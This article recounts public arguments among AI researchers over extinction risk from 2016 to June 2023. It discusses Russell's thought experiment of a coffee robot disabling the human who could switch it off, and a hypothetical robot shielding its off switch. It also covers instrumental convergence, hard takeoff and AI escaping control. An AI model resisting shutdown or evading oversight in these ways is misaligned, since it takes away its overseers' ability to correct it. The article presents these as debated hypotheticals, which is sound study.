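# Public clashes between deep learning researchers over AI extinction risk, 2023 to 2025

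## The researchers involved and their arguments before ChatGPT

Between 2023 and 2025, several of the best-known researchers in deep learning argued in public over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, engineers build a neural network, a large web of simple artificial neurons, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections until the network does a task well. The arguments took place mostly on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). They followed OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued that the danger was overblown, while Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it was real.

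Extinction risk, or existential risk, is the chance that AI kills all humans or permanently ends their control over their own future. The participants often did not distinguish between these outcomes, although people could survive but depend on machines they no longer control. Some sceptics thought the risk was negligible, while others thought ordinary engineering could manage it. LeCun moved between these two positions, sometimes within one post.

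### The participants and their stakes

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* describes their individual contributions. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which measures a network's error at its output and passes it backwards so that the network can correct itself. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detectors across a whole image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, patterns of neuron activation that represent words and let a network process text. LeCun had also been a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s.

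Journalists called Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the godfathers of AI. Their quarrel was news because people without technical training usually settle a technical dispute by deferring to experts, and here the experts disagreed. The disagreement puzzled the participants too. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) asked how rational colleagues with shared humanist values could disagree so strongly. Part of the answer may lie in how they won the Turing Award. All three had spent years correctly defending neural networks against a field that thought them hopeless. In 2019, Hinton advised young scientists with good intuitions to follow them, whatever other people say. By 2023, he and LeCun were both following their intuitions, which had led them to opposite views of extinction risk.

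Before ChatGPT, the disagreement between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun was barely visible because all three thought human-level AI was a long way off. Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, recalls that Hinton was already warning in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But Hinton also thought then that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070, and he told Lambert that he cared much more about events within his children's lifetime than later ones. Bengio gave a talk in 2017 urging his audience to set aside their fears. When Lambert told him that this sounded like what LeCun was saying in 2023, Bengio agreed that he "used to say the same thing".

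Each of the researchers had interests that opponents could point to. LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta had released Llama 2 as an open model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its weights (the connection strengths set during training). People in the dispute usually called such models "open source", but Fast Company's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative* notes that purists object to the term because Meta kept the training data closed. Rules against releasing powerful models would have directly hurt Meta's strategy. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he conceded that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent", and added that it also let him see the company's real motives.

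Hinton had worked at Google for a decade and left in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), he still had money invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive thought talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of the technology. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, the Montreal research institute. According to the same report, he was the only one of the three who never took a job with a tech giant, though he was advising Microsoft in 2019.

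Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, had co-founded the Google Brain research team and the course company Coursera, and run AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2023 he was selling AI courses and investing in AI start-ups, so he stood to lose from rules that made models expensive to build. He was also an old friend of the three laureates.

Tegmark and Yudkowsky came from outside deep learning. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked since the 2000s on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Both organisations are funded by donations, largely from people who share their worries, and sceptics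 could treat that as a financial interest too. Yudkowsky is associated with the idea of a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. If a hard takeoff is possible, it undermines LeCun's argument, which has always been that engineers will correct the mistakes.

### LeCun's half-joking post of 2016

LeCun was making that case on Facebook years before ChatGPT. In early 2016 he posted two paragraphs inside mock markup tags that marked them as not really serious. In the first, he wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and at least a few decades away. He argued that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and a complete disregard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

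According to the second paragraph, machines were already superhuman at narrow tasks such as chess, but nobody knew how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. If somebody did build a malevolent AGI, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. With equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because the AGI would have to spend part of its resources on taking over the world.

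Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, answered LeCun on 13 February in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He saw no disagreement about timing, since people like him had also been saying that the danger was decades off. He mainly objected to the word "malevolent", because he knew of nobody who feared malice. The worry was about instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to stay switched on and gain resources, with harm to people as a side effect.

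To explain the harm, he quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because the objective doesn't constrain them. A delivery robot scored only on speed, for example, loses no points for hitting a vase or a sleeping dog in its path. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the result can be terrible even if no one built in a bad intention.

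This does not refute LeCun outright, since he could answer that leaving out the vase *is* the stupid engineering mistake. But LeCun thinks disaster would take many blunders at once, while Russell's argument implies that a single omission may be enough if the system is powerful.

### The coffee robot, 2019

The two men debated directly in the autumn of 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short opinion piece in *Scientific American* about where the wish to dominate comes from. LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence supplies only the means to reach a goal, and that animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so they need no such instinct and will serve whatever goals people set. As an example of intelligence without a drive to dominate, they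 pointed to orangutans, which live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other. They took other dangers seriously, including AI weapons and lost jobs.

LeCun linked the piece on Facebook, and a long thread followed, which is preserved on the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell replied with a toy problem in the form of a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and tries to collect as much reward as it can. His robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has a small probability of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human.

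Russell gave no numbers, but simple arithmetic illustrates his argument. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the human interferes before it arrives. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*. Pressing the button first has an expected value of 1, assuming that the button always works and pressing it has no downside. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan whenever *p* is above zero, even if the chance of interference is one in a million. The robot protects itself because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a taste for power.

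Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
- Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour turned up, much as education and law do for people.
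- Physics limits even the cleverest machine, and it can be attacked; a virus has no intelligence and still kills people.
- A second machine, specialised in neutralising the first, will win every time if it has similar computing resources.

The fifth is the joke of 2016, this time without the tags.

The first answer is much weaker than the other two. Under it, Russell is still right for as long as the errand lasts, and it doesn't help with a goal that never finishes, such as making money on the stock market (another commenter's example). In the toy problem, the second and third answers amount to a penalty *c* for disabling the human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*, so a modest penalty is enough. Zador reached a similar conclusion by arguing that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and that if this risk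 exceeds *p*, attacking is a bad plan even for the robot's own goal.

Zador then added, as reassurance, that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he was trying to prevent. The exchange strongly supports Russell's argument, because a penalty for harming the human would not stop the robot from putting up the forcefield. The designer would have to anticipate that method too, along with any others the robot could use.

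Russell replied more broadly that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time. He wanted to abandon what he called the standard model of AI, which takes the objective as fixed and known. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear to them. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as an example of his point. Facebook's system was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, and its makers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as the process working normally, since the company corrected the bad effects when they appeared.

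He also thought the discussion was premature, because AI systems in 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to any objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from that task. He wrote that "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

The argument made surprising progress for a public one. It began with LeCun complaining that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*, and Russell sarcastically asked Zador whether two and two still made four. But near the end LeCun listed points he and Russell might agree on. These were that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, that objectives must therefore be open to change, and that people must change them when bad effects emerge. He suggested that the remaining risk, which he thought was low, was accidentally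 building a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify.

Bengio, who acted as a moderator for much of the thread, suggested that the others disagreed because LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment, while Russell was not, given what could happen in the other 0.1%. LeCun had proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and a second judges them. Bengio, whose own laboratory had produced that technique, answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output. In his last comment, he wrote that as agents become more powerful, cheating gets easier for them and each misalignment does more harm, which leaves little time or warning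 in which to react. LeCun's whole position assumed there would be enough of both to repair problems. Even so, Bengio judged in his 2023 post that he had paid too little attention in those years to the possibility of losing control.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that everyone in the thread had missed the proper question. In his view, Russell had shown that seeking power *can* be optimal and LeCun had shown that it need not be, but they should have debated how probable it is, given the objectives that real systems are likely to have. That seems right, and it explains why neither man could refute the other with an example.

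### How Twitter presents an argument

By 2023 the argument had moved to Twitter, where an ordinary post held 280 characters. Paying subscribers could write up to 4,000 from February of that year, 10,000 from April and 25,000 from June, according to Social Media Today (2023). Users could like a post, repost it unchanged, reply underneath it or quote-post it, which showed it to their own followers with a comment added. Twitter explained in 2023 that about half of its For You feed came from accounts the reader did not follow, and that a neural network ranked the posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, reposts and replies. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the software estimated the probability of each kind of response, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. It also multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts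 by two to four, though he warned that their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. In the weights that Social Media Today lists, a reader's reply counts 13.5 and a reply that the author then engages with counts 75, so posts likely to start a back-and-forth rank higher, whatever the quality of the exchange. A subscriber could have posted all five of LeCun's answers to Russell at full length, but many readers might have first seen them in an opponent's quote-post, with a one-line comment dismissing them.

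## March to May 2023: LeCun against Yudkowsky and Tegmark

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and he wrote in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. LeCun and Ng thought even a six-month pause would be a mistake. Over the next few weeks, LeCun argued with Yudkowsky and Tegmark on Twitter.

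### The pause letter and the video against it

LeCun and Ng set out their case in an online conversation on 7 April. LeCun said that calling for a delay in research looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", and he compared it to the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. He conceded that printing had led to religious wars, but said that it had also spread science and democracy, and that the Ottoman Empire, which stopped it, became an intellectual backwater. He wanted governments to regulate AI products, as they do drugs and aircraft, and to leave research alone.

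But later in the conversation, LeCun said that OpenAI's releases were product development rather than research, and he complained that the company had gone from a fairly open laboratory to one that revealed nothing about how its models worked. By that account, GPT-4 was a product, and the letter would mostly have paused product development, where he accepted some regulation. His charge of obscurantism fits a ban on AI research much better than it fits the letter's proposal.

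Ng mostly objected that a pause was impractical. Laboratories and countries were competing, so he didn't expect them to slow down voluntarily, and he thought laws forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". He also argued that if AGI was 50 years away, a six-month pause now would achieve little. He preferred more public money for safety research, and more transparency and auditing.

That last argument depends on the timing. LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but he did not think GPT-4 was close. He said that such models trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day some 22,000 years. (This is correct for someone who reads about 260 words a minute.) A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no company had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. The comparison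 shows that people learn from far less data than LLMs do. It is weaker evidence about danger, because a machine that learns inefficiently can still surpass every person, as chess programs have.

LeCun also thought it very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build a super-intelligent system but "not smart enough to design good objectives" for it. He was repeating his 2016 argument about stupid engineering mistakes. Ng's own example of progress counts against this argument. Ng praised instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a model that only continues a text into one that follows requests, because it had made models much less toxic. But OpenAI built GPT-3 before it had worked out how to control the model's behavior, and Ng admitted that the newer models were "far from perfect" and still made things up.

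Many supporters of the letter cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for splicing together DNA from different organisms. Ng thought those rules had been a good idea, because a virus can escape from a laboratory and no government can switch it off. He saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping. It would have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he thought implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. He also thought governments could order companies to shut down their servers.

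However, Ng also praised Meta for releasing LLaMA, and LeCun predicted that people would soon run LLMs on modest hardware, possibly their phones. Closing a data centre would not stop copies running on other people's machines, so Ng's reassurance holds for closed models but not for the open ones that both men wanted more of.

Someone in the audience asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial of a product caused real harm, as opposed to "imagined harm", the company should stop deploying that product, but he would still not stop AI research. He pointed out that the first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that people added safety measures over time.

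### The exchange with Yudkowsky

LeCun and Yudkowsky argued directly on Twitter in late April, beginning with the kind of AI that LeCun wanted to build, which would choose its actions by optimising explicit objectives while it ran. LeCun claimed that such a system was guaranteed to pursue its objectives, so the remaining task was to choose good ones, and he thought this was easier than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a clever machine would pursue whatever objectives it had. He thought the whole problem was making those objectives match what people want.

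LeCun answered that people had plenty of experience setting objectives for super-intelligent entities. They had made laws to align groups with the common good ever since they began forming groups, and corporate law was the modern version. Yudkowsky asked whether LeCun was really staking the life of everyone on Earth on this. He said LeCun's argument required that people could align superhuman AI about as well as laws align companies, and that this much alignment was enough for humanity to survive.

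LeCun then told Yudkowsky that his scaremongering was already hurting people and might drive somebody to violence. Another user brought up Yudkowsky's recent appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman had asked for his advice to high-school students and Yudkowsky had told them not to expect a long life. LeCun added that a high-school student had written to him about falling into a deep depression after reading predictions of an AI apocalypse.

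Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was "a lead employee at… Facebook" and had himself contributed to many cases of teenage depression, but admitted that this could not justify his own conduct. On the substance, he argued that if an asteroid is falling towards Earth, the fact that the news depresses students is not a good reason to keep quiet.

LeCun responded that scaremongering about an asteroid that doesn't exist depresses people for no reason. He defended Facebook as a free service that billions of people find useful, with side effects that the company was working to reduce. He compared it to cars, saying that people had reduced accidents by making cars and roads safer, not by banning driving. He thought AI involved the same trade-off, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that the smallest mistake would doom humanity.

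Yudkowsky took this as a concession that the real question was whether the asteroid existed, and he went back to corporations. He thought it strange to treat a company as an example of something much smarter than a human. Meta's employees, all armed with spears, could certainly overrun a lone defender with one spear, but he did not think intelligence adds up in this way. He cited the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a huge crowd who voted on each move with help from strong players. "Humans really scale very poorly, IMO," he wrote, and he doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every dimension than the mathematician John von Neumann.

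The jab about Facebook was memorable but a poor argument. LeCun had said in the April video that he was not involved in Meta's content policy. Some readers reasonably thought a chief scientist still shared responsibility for what his company's AI did to its users, but that has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. Facebook is more relevant as an example of a company correcting an AI system after it did harm. LeCun had told Russell in 2019 that Facebook had done this with its ranking software, and he repeated in the video that the company had predicted some side effects and fixed others when they occurred. Correcting a system afterward works only if the harm leaves people able to fix it.

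LeCun also posted that scientists must learn not to delude themselves, and that they learn this by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review. At least one reader suspected that he was aiming at Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. The argument was awkward for LeCun because Hinton and Bengio had the same training and were more worried about AI than he was.

### Corporations as a model for superhuman AI

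LeCun's comparison of AI to companies is better than many of his critics acknowledged. A large company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as the public good. Laws keep most companies within tolerable limits even though no regulator understands every decision they make, so controlling something doesn't always require fully understanding it.

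The AI policy researcher Daniel Eth pointed out that the first experience with large corporations had gone badly. The East India Company raised its own armies and came to rule much of India. The British Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, a century after the conquests began, and people in India suffered under company rule in the meantime. A defender of LeCun could answer that the law still won in the end, but the Crown won because it was stronger than the company. If an AI became more powerful than every government, no one could take control from it in the same way.

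Another difference is that companies consist of people. Employees can refuse an order or report a crime to the police. They also need food and air, so a company's plan that would kill everybody would also kill its own staff, customers and shareholders. The people inside a company help keep it in check, and LeCun's analogy gives no reason to expect a similar check in a machine.

The dispute about how well groups think depends partly on what "superintelligent" means. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective one combines many minds, and a quality one thinks better than any person can. Corporations come closest to the collective form, although Bostrom reserves even that term for systems much more powerful than any existing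 group of people. LeCun's experience with companies is therefore of a weak version of collective superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was mainly worried about quality superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's chess example was also unusually favourable to him, because a side in chess makes only one move at a time, however many players it has. One reader of the exchange objected that most economic work is different, because more people can do more things at once. Building electric cars, for instance, scales more like an army than a chess game. Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into any other game, which suggests that the crowd played far better than its average member could have.

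Another reader replied that a company can do some jobs many times faster than one person, but it is not many times better at finding a loophole in corporate law. Somebody in the group has to have the hard insight, so the group may do no better than its best member. Finding loopholes is also closer than making cars to what worries people about AI, which is that a system will get around the rules its makers set. Yudkowsky was probably wrong that people scale poorly in general, but his argument was stronger for this kind of task.

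LeCun's confidence in laws may have come from his own job. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that LeCun had seen AI help manage misinformation at Facebook and so was understandably annoyed when people called misinformation a major risk of AI. This fits the April video, where LeCun said language models had greatly improved Facebook's detection of hate speech. The commenter also thought that LeCun then failed to imagine any other kind of risk. That is unfair, since he had discussed loss of control with Russell at length in 2019, but most of his examples of AI going wrong and being fixed did come from products like Facebook's.

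### Turbojets and the question of warning

On 27 April, LeCun replied to Tegmark by comparing work on alignment to studying the safety of turbojets in 1920. He had already asked in the video how anyone could design safe jet engines before inventing the aeroplane, and in another post that spring he compared discussions of AI safety to discussions of airliner safety in 1890. The first turbojets ran in 1937, so an engineer in 1920 could not have tested one to learn which parts would fail.

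The best defence of LeCun draws on how engineers made flying safe. In one post, he wrote that engineers usually build a prototype, try it at a small scale, fix the problems and only then deploy it widely, at which point governments set safety standards. Aviation became safer as investigators learned from many crashes. LeCun did not expect human-level AI to be a larger version of ChatGPT, and he had a rough design of his own. One reader who defended him quoted Ivan Vendrov, who argued that if LeCun's design came to dominate, safety work would look much like work on self-driving cars. Engineers could understand and debug each component on its own, but they would need extensive testing to catch unexpected interactions between the components and the world.

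Part of the quarrel was about what future AI would look like. LeCun's optimism makes more sense if engineers can inspect its parts and read its objectives. But if it emerges from training, as LLMs do, nobody writes its objectives down in a form an engineer can check. Neither side could settle this in April 2023. LeCun was right that some safety questions have to wait for a design, but others, such as instrumental convergence, don't depend on its details.

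The comparison also assumes that people will survive the early failures. An aeroplane crash kills people on board, but others can study the wreckage and improve the next design. Yudkowsky expected that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. LeCun answered that a hard takeoff was "utterly impossible". If he was right, engineers would meet many smaller failures first, and the history of aviation would be a good guide. But that history is not evidence against a hard takeoff, because aeroplanes cannot rapidly improve their own designs.

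LeCun sometimes sounded as if there were no risk at all. He repeated his 2019 line about the sex of angels and added that, at worst, people would not find a good way to make the systems safe and so would not deploy them.

A commenter on a transcript of the exchange thought LeCun was making a more moderate claim, that people would be able to see the threat and would stop, rather than that there was no threat. The commenter argued that the real disagreement was therefore about how much warning people would get and how reliably institutions such as Meta would stop if they couldn't make their AI safe. This dispute is much narrower than the one on Twitter. It also leaves the two sides some common ground, because anyone who relies on seeing the danger in time should want good ways to measure it and institutions able to slow down if the measurements look bad.

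If somebody is about to build a dangerous system, LeCun's plan works only if clear warning signs appear in time and every company able to build the system then stops. If the signs have a 90% chance of appearing in time, and there is a 90% chance that every company stops once they do, the plan has a 19% chance of failing. Even at 99% each, it has about a 2% chance of failing. Nobody in the exchange gave figures like these, but they illustrate why someone can find LeCun's two assumptions plausible and still worry about extinction.

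LeCun had respectable support on warning time. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) had shared a gloomy view of companies that May in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, but on 1 June, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the view that new AI risks would be visible long before they arrived. He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that runaway AI would probably take a significant scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. However, such an advance may not give much notice. The commenter on the transcript also thought a very sudden takeoff was unlikely, but gave more than a 10% chance to one that took months. Months might be enough time to notice a problem, but they are very little time to write a law or agree on a treaty.

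The claim that companies would stop is harder to defend. Schneier had passed on a gloomy view from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued that it will always be possible to build an AI that puts shareholder value above all else. Chiang expected most companies to prefer that AI to one constrained by somebody's principles. Ng, arguing against the pause letter, had also said that competition made it impractical to ask laboratories to slow down. If laboratories could not pause for six months when a thousand experts asked them to, it isn't obvious that they would give up a profitable system over an ambiguous warning sign. LeCun might say that real harm is far more persuasive than a letter. That is probably true, but then companies would stop only after harm had occurred, and the harm would have to be limited.

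Not deploying a system is also a weaker safeguard than LeCun suggested. Someone leaked LLaMA's weights online in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers only. LLaMA was not dangerous in the sense at issue here, but the leak showed that a company can lose control of a model it never released to the public.

### The charge that warnings harm the public

LeCun kept returning to the harm he thought the warnings did, and expanded on it in posts quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. The article is undated, but it credits an image to X, as Twitter was renamed in July 2023, and describes the other researcher, François Chollet, as working at Google, which he left in November 2024. The remarks therefore came at least a few months after the argument with Yudkowsky.

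A Twitter user called Angantýr shared messages from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI. One member described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. LeCun responded by calling the people who spread predictions of doom "apocalyptic cults". He accepted that fear can be useful when it focuses people on finding solutions, but said that people who hear prophecies of certain doom see no way out, become depressed and give up. He also said it was necessary to oppose a small number of radicals because they had "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and a major influence on policymakers.

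Chollet had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement, some because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years and others because they expected it to bring abundance by then. He called both groups eschatological cults, meaning cults built around the end of the world, and told people to keep paying into their pensions.

The messages are good evidence that some people suffered, but not of how many. Angantýr opposed what he called a "malicious ideology" and chose which messages to share, and people who joined a campaign against AI were probably already more frightened than most. He also said that the ideas did not affect everyone in the group in the same way. As Yudkowsky had said with his asteroid example, people's distress is not evidence of whether the predictions are true. But it is a good reason not to overstate them. Telling teenagers that they will probably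 die young does far more harm if the true risk is 1% than if it is 90%, and Yudkowsky spoke as though he knew the risk was high.

In May 2026, LeCun made the same complaint about warnings of mass job losses from AI, calling them destructive and comparing AI to earlier technological revolutions (Fortune, 2026). He had said in the 2023 video that there was no intrinsic qualitative difference between AI and earlier technologies, and his views on extinction and jobs both rest on that belief.

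### What Hinton and Bengio thought

Calling the worried researchers a cult did not explain why Bengio had signed the pause letter. When an audience member asked LeCun about this in the April video, he called Bengio "a very good friend" and attributed their disagreement to politics. He said Bengio disliked companies controlling the technology for profit and developing it in secret, and LeCun agreed with him about the secrecy. He did not suggest that Bengio was afraid of extinction.

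LeCun went further in a Facebook discussion in late April with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. LeCun wrote that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter and published a statement saying that not even leading experts could be certain that AI tools would never be used in ways "catastrophic to society". He added that Hinton had said in a widely shared video that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and had offered no assurance that the chance was tiny.

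LeCun answered that "he", apparently Bengio, was worried about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems. LeCun doubted that he feared a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff, a pun on Yudkowsky and Luddite. The distinction between catastrophe and extinction was fair, and Aaronson had already noted that many risks to civilisation fall short of extinction. Bengio's April statement was about people using AI in catastrophic ways, so it did not show that he expected AI to kill everyone. But LeCun had also narrowed his claim to hard takeoffs. Someone can give extinction a significant probability without believing in a hard takeoff, for example if they expect people to hand over control gradually.

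A few days later, on 1 May, the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He told the newspaper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Two days later, he told a conference that it was quite conceivable that humanity was just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He gave no probability, so LeCun could still have argued about the word "significant", but leaving a job of ten years to warn the public suggests that Hinton did not consider the risk negligible.

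Bengio moved more gradually. On 22 May, he published a post on how rogue AI could arise. He argued that if machines can reach human-level intelligence, they can also surpass it, because computers have advantages over brains, such as being able to copy and share what they learn quickly. A superintelligent system that acted on its own goals could then endanger humanity unless those goals included human wellbeing. The argument was conditional, and Bengio gave no numerical estimate of the risk. But he was now writing about machines that might themselves threaten the human species, as well as about companies and governments misusing them. LeCun's description of his friends' views was already doubtful for Hinton when LeCun wrote it, and within a month it no longer fitted Bengio either.

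## June 2023: the dispute in a staged debate and in longer conversation

Eight days after his post on rogue AI, Bengio signed a much blunter warning. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), but LeCun had not signed by that day.

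The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It still counts against LeCun's description of Hinton's and Bengio's views in April, because it ranks the risk with nuclear war, and people who considered the risk insignificant would be unlikely to sign it.

In June, some of the same researchers argued about extinction at greater length than Twitter allowed. Bengio, Tegmark and LeCun took part in a public debate in Toronto, and Ng recorded conversations with Hinton and Bengio.

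### The arguments on stage

The Munk Debates are a Toronto series in which the audience votes on a motion before and after the debate, and the side that gains votes wins. Bengio and Tegmark argued on 22 June that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, had already opposed Russell on a similar motion in an episode of the series, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

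Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts.

Tegmark spoke first. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, he argued that technology's power to do damage had grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. Fixing faults one at a time, as LeCun proposed, works for weaker technologies, but he did not think it would work for superhuman AI. He described three routes to disaster:

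- A rogue AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests, and people die as a by-product, much as humans have wiped out species by clearing rainforest.
- A malicious person tells an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible.
- Companies run by AI outcompete those run by people, armies and governments come under the same pressure, and humans end up neither in control nor needed.

The third route could permanently end human control long before it killed anyone. The sceptics replied that nobody knows whether handing decisions to AI makes a company perform better, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Tegmark's side answered that workers could turn to mental work when machines became stronger than people, but that superhuman AI would leave them nothing to turn to. That answer is convincing if superhuman AI arrives, but the sceptics' reply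 rests on doubt about whether it will.

LeCun presented safety as an engineering problem. He repeated his turbojet comparison, this time setting it in 1930. He said engineers would start with a system about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved well, and only then build a cleverer one. The design he had defended against Yudkowsky would also have safety constraints and emotions such as empathy built in. He told Griffiths that if people found they could not make such a machine safe, "we're just not going to build it". His examples were nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear spacecraft, both of which people gave up as too dangerous.

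Orion is a poor example of builders stopping voluntarily. The spacecraft would have flown by setting off nuclear bombs behind it, and the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space helped end the project. Governments had to agree on a ban, which supports Tegmark's call for regulation at least as well as it supports LeCun's confidence.

*Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Bengio's reply to LeCun. Bengio found it interesting that LeCun kept proposing solutions to the safety problem, "which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". He added that companies' interests can differ from society's, and pointed to fossil fuel companies that had hidden the damage they did.

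LeCun made a bigger concession before the debate, when Griffiths asked each speaker which opposing argument they took most seriously. He said that autoregressive LLMs, which write one word or part of a word at a time, are "intrinsically unsafe", and that this would matter if larger versions of them could reach human-level intelligence. He didn't think they could. He bet that these models would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that can plan and are easier to control. He had designed such a system, but nobody had built it, and he admitted that "we don't know if it works".

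His confidence therefore depended on forecasts that the field would abandon LLMs and that an untested replacement would be controllable. If the first forecast is wrong and LLMs reach human level, the result is unsafe by his own account. This condition makes his position much easier to understand, but it had been hard to find in his short posts.

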